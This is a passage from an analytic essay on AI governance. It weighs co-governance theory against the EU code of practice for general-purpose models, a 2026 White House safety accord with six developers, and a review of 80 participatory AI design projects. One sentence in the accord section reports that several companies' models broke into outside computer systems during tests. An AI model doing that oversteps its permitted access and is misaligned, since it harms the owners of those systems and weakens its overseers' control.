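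One possible principle is that governments ought to choose whatever method produces the most effective rules, and Varone and colleagues rely mainly on it. Joint rule-making is then justified only if it works better than the alternatives, and the existence of networks doesn't show that it does. Research on environmental decisions is somewhat encouraging, but it concerns a different field, and its results depended partly on what the participants wanted.

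Another possible justification is the Harvard chapter's premise that people ought to have a say in decisions that affect them. Elections already give everyone a say, but the chapter argues that they are occasional, while co-governance is continuous. This is a fair point, but participation in co-governance can be unequal, and the chapter defines the core of democracy as an equal say. The 14,000 participants in Porto Alegre were about one per cent of the city's residents. People with time to attend gain influence over those without it, which is one reason the legislature's approval mattered.

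The chapter also treats public support for open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify, as a sign that people want AI to be governed democratically. This inference is weak, because a programmer may want free access to a model and have no interest in sitting on a citizens' assembly.

The two premises also favour different people. Choosing members for their knowledge puts developers and universities first, while choosing them because AI affects them puts patients, workers and the general public first, and means a company's directors deserve no more influence than anyone else. Proposals for multi-stakeholder governance usually include both groups, but the claim that AI affects everybody cannot justify a board with five companies and one patients' group.

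### Public services and private developers

It is also unclear whether Osborne's theory suits AI governance at all. He wrote about public services, and even his 2022 editorial on AI is about its use in them, but AI developers are mostly private companies selling products. In his comparison of the regimes, "regulatory" describes the state under NPM.

That label shouldn't matter much, because it refers to a state that supervises those it has handed its own work to. When a ministry, several companies and some campaigners negotiate over AI rules, they may well form one of the policy-making networks that Osborne also had in mind.

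Relational contracts hold such networks together. They suit partners who need each other, as the council and the charity do, because each can put pressure on the other. But a company that sells a general-purpose model around the world may hardly need any one government. Regulation also differs from a contract because it has to bind companies that never agreed to it.

If the care software sends carers to the wrong houses, the council can demand a correction or refuse to renew the contract, and it would be wise to ask carers and families what is going wrong. NPG can help here, as it can with public procurement of AI in general. But suppose the software runs on another company's model, and criminals elsewhere are using the same model to write convincing fraudulent letters. The council's contract gives it no power over that use. Only a public authority with jurisdiction over the developer can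 impose a rule, whether or not it consults others first.

### Whether shared rule-making strengthens industry

A paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, objects that co-regulation can deepen the power of industry. This might happen because whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else will argue about, and because a large company can send paid specialists to every meeting, while a charity may struggle to send one volunteer. In *Shared responsibility, unequal power*, Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) map the parties involved in the EU's recent digital laws, including the AI Act, and treat unequal power as a limitation of the multi-stakeholder approach.

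Advocates of co-governance know that large companies could gain too much influence over the rules. The Harvard chapter describes a friendly US Senate hearing in 2023 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with senators that AI needed regulation. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for it before. Some observers feared that the leading firms would end up writing the rules, to the disadvantage of smaller competitors.

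The chapter offers two replies, both borrowed from Kevin Wei and colleagues. The first is that industry influence is not always capture. Wei and colleagues use that word only for influence that leads regulators to put private interests unjustly above public ones, and they consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable. This is reasonable, but it does not help anyone recognise capture when it happens, especially if only the companies know what their systems can do.

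The second reply is to give everyone else better access to the process, so that officials do not hear only from industry. The chapter cites Porto Alegre, where capture reportedly became less frequent. But residents there could see whether the city had paved a road, whereas a patients' group on an AI board cannot inspect a model in the same way. Without the developer's test results, the group has to rely on the developer's claims. Giving such groups more seats will do little about this unless the law also forces companies to disclose what they know.

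Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor instead emphasize the public's ability to contest how AI is governed. Contesting a rule is different from helping to write it. A carers' association could challenge a weak safety standard for scheduling software without having sat on the committee that drafted it. Supporters of co-governance can answer that challenges come late, when changes are expensive, the same complaint Varone and colleagues make about regulation. But an association that has spent a year negotiating the standard and has endorsed the compromise will find it much harder to attack.

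## What existing arrangements for AI show

Advocates of multi-stakeholder governance often assume that participants in a process gain some authority over its result. Three sources of evidence help to check this for AI: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, an agreement between the White House and six companies, and a review of 80 projects that involved people in designing AI systems. None was designed to test New Public Governance, so they can illustrate the theory or count against parts of it, but they can't settle whether it is right.

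### How the EU code came about

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. Article 53 requires these companies to document their models and to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires the makers of the few most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act leaves most of the practical details open, so the AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps outsiders draw up codes of practice. If they produce no adequate code, the Commission may write common rules itself.

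Work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI began in September 2024, and the AI Office organised the process. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included model providers, smaller firms, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society organisations. Representatives of the member states and international observers also took part, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The stakeholders, representatives and observers commented on several drafts.

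The finished AI Code of Practice contained copyright provisions that participants had not been shown during the nine months of drafting, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. It also reported that the Commission held a last workshop in early July 2025 to win support for the code, which large technology firms were still resisting. The code was published on 10 July.

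A company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove another way that it meets them.

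The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

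The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry groups mostly said the code was still too restrictive, while civil society and safety groups said the drafters deferred too much to technology companies. Each side had a reason to complain whatever was in the text, so their complaints don't show that the code struck a fair balance.

Access was unequal in at least one respect. The Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, because the providers would have to follow the code. This made practical sense because the providers know most about their own models, but it also let them make their case without anyone present to dispute it.

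### The code and Osborne's table

On four points of Osborne's comparison of the regimes, the code partly resembles a network and partly rests on hierarchy:

| | NPG, according to Osborne | Resemblance to a network | Reliance on hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the state | Plural and pluralist | More than 1,000 parties gave input | EU legislators fixed the duties; the Commission and the AI Board judged the code |
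| Resource allocation | Networks; relational contracts | Companies choose whether to sign, and signatories meet in a taskforce | The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and the Act also binds companies that don't sign |
| Emphasis | Negotiating values, meaning and relationships | Participants argued over what the duties require in practice | Participants could not change the duties themselves |
| Value base | Dispersed and contested | Industry and campaigners wanted opposite changes | The experts could finish the text without agreement |

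The code fits Osborne's description best on emphasis. If a law requires "adequate" home care, a council, a charity and a care firm might negotiate whether that means one visit a day or two. The code's drafters negotiated the meaning of a law in much the same way when they worked out how a company should document a model or manage its risks.

The code fits Osborne's model least well on resource allocation, because it distributes no public money and delivers no public service. It somewhat resembles a relational contract, because the signatories have set up a taskforce to apply the code consistently, so the relationship continues after they sign. But partners in a relational contract can usually end the relationship, whereas a company that leaves the code remains subject to the Act as long as it offers its models in Europe.

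The hierarchy has also become stronger since most of the companies signed. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict it or remove it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers affect how much influence companies have over a voluntary code. Peters warned that networks often settle for whatever their least willing member will accept. The 13 experts didn't need everyone's consent, so no participant could veto a sentence of the code. But a code that the main developers refused to sign would have achieved little, so even impartial drafters had reason to worry more about a company's objections than about a charity's. The threat of enforcement reduces this pressure, because a company gains less by staying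 out.

Public authorities endorsed the code, so citizens who think it is too weak know whom to blame. It is less clear whether those authorities could realistically have refused. The Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the code appeared. Rejecting the code would have left companies with new obligations and no agreed way to meet them, although the Commission could then have written its own rules. According to the IAPP, some of the elected politicians who had drafted the Act pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken it.

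The code is therefore a good example of co-regulation, and of meta-governance as well, but much weaker evidence that networks have replaced hierarchy.

### The White House accord

The United States has chosen an arrangement with far less basis in law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

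*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

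The accord contained no dates. After meeting the government's AI task force in early December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could meet its commitment to hire an auditor by 31 December even if the auditor took two years to report.

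Few people took part in the meetings. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the President, the Speaker of the House and technology executives in its account of the September meeting, but nobody from a university, a union or a civil society group. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended, although Amazon is not a signatory. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. The same six companies attended the December meeting with the task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs.

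Nobody can enforce the accord itself. The government announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company hires its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's board. If a board ignores a bad report, the accord gives the public no way to find out or object.

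Other laws might still apply. When the White House obtained similar pledges from AI companies in 2023, a law firm argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them. The Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise may count as deception. This argument would be easier to make about a promise to hire an auditor by a set date than about a vague promise of "robust" controls. The Commission would also have to be willing to sue over an agreement that the President has praised as self-policing.

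Trump justified leaving so much to the companies by telling reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for outsiders to get into. This is the argument from knowledge again, and it still lacks the premise that whoever understands a product should also police it. It also fits badly with the accord, which relies on outside auditors to do what Trump considers so hard.

Some signatories regard the accord as incomplete. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used much the same words. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress did so, the accord would move towards the European model, although companies would have written the first version without the thousand other participants.

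The accord fits Osborne's table better than the EU code does in one respect. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, with no penalties behind the agreement, which makes it more like a relational contract. But the accord involves only a handful of executives and officials, which is hardly a pluralist state, and contested values are easier to manage because most of the people who would contest them are absent. A highly networked arrangement can therefore exclude nearly everyone it affects, so showing that AI governance happens through networks does little to show whether it is inclusive.

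Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the EU's list of signatories to the code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both, so some companies will join an arrangement that can be enforced. Companies that sign the code accept methods that a regulator will check, while those that sign the accord choose who checks them.

### Eighty projects that invited people in

Neither arrangement gives ordinary people much of a role, but AI designers have often invited them to take part. A post on the OECD's AI website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, most of which only consulted people on narrow details. The review is almost certainly *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which has the same number of cases and main finding. The 80 cases are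 research papers about designing AI systems, so they concern products and services, not rules for the industry.

Delgado and colleagues searched a large digital library of computing research and the proceedings of leading AI conferences, using terms such as "participatory design" together with "machine learning". They kept papers that described actual AI systems designed with participatory methods, and left out those that only recommended or criticised such methods. Two of the researchers classified each paper and discussed any disagreements until they agreed. The team also interviewed 12 people who had written some of the papers.

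To judge how much power participants had, the team asked why a project involved people, what they could influence, who they were and how they took part. It placed the answers on a scale with four levels:

- A project *consults* people when it collects their preferences, for example by asking them to rank some options.
- It *includes* them when they discuss options that somebody else has prepared.
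- It *collaborates* with them when they help create the options.
- People *own* a project when they help set the procedure and also decide the outcome.

Most projects were at the level of consultation:

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
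| Take part throughout the design process | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders chose the participants. Most of the projects involved people in roughly the way the firm developing software for home carers' visits would if it held one workshop and asked carers how the schedule should look on their phones. The carers would have no say in whether the software should prioritise short journeys over regular visits, which matters far more to them and to the people they look after.

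The interviews help explain the pattern. Researchers in companies, universities and public bodies said they lacked time and money and that their organisations had already set the priorities. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. Another had started with people who were easy to contact and regretted leaving out the groups the project was supposed to benefit.

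The zero in the last row of the table may partly reflect which projects were sampled. Delgado and colleagues note that these were AI projects from the start, and a group that persuaded its designers to abandon AI would probably never have appeared in a paper about designing an AI system. The search also covered only published computing research, so it may have missed processes run by local councils or community groups. But researchers who describe their work as participatory probably care more about participation than most developers do, so ordinary commercial projects may well give people even less power.

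The OECD.AI post adds that participation usually ends when a system launches, and that control then returns to those who built or commissioned it. Its author wants frameworks to distinguish giving input to someone else's decision from having binding power over how a system operates. In Malawi, the author's team is developing a crisis-reporting system in which community councils are meant to oversee the data, model updates and deployment. The author describes this work as an early experiment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than AI projects normally budget for.

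On the same scale, most of the EU code's 1,000 stakeholders fall somewhere between consultation and inclusion, because they commented on drafts that the experts had written. Only model providers could refuse to sign, so the difference in power between them and the other stakeholders was greater than it appears from a list of participants, and adding another thousand commenters would not have reduced it.

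### Whether joint rule-making causes better rules

A single case can show that something is possible. The EU code shows that 13 experts can take comments from more than 1,000 parties and finish a detailed text in about ten months. A single case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that anyone who takes part in a process shares in its decisions. But nobody knows what the Commission would have written alone, so the EU case cannot show that joint drafting made the code better.

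Comparing the code with the accord shows little about whether wider participation makes governance work better. The code drew on many more participants, but it also has stronger enforcement, which comes from the AI Act, a law that existed before the drafting began. If the European rules turn out to work better, the reason may be the law rather than the wider participation.

Comparing companies that signed the code with those that didn't would have a similar problem. A careful company may sign because the code requires little that it isn't already doing. Its good record afterwards would then result from its existing habits, not the code. It is also too early for this comparison, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

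Researchers could learn more by comparing the successive drafts and matching each change to the comments that preceded it. This could show whose objections altered the text, which is the evidence of real influence that Hughes's argument requires. If companies' comments often led to changes and campaigners' rarely did, the complaint about deference would look much stronger. The comparison would not show whether that influence made the rule better or worse.

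An experiment could get closer to the causal question. A regulator could ask officials and a mixed group to draft the same provision separately, then have independent experts rate both versions without knowing who wrote them. With enough provisions, assigned at random, the ratings would show whether joint drafting tends to produce better text. The regulator would first have to define "better", and companies, copyright holders and safety campaigners would probably each define it differently.
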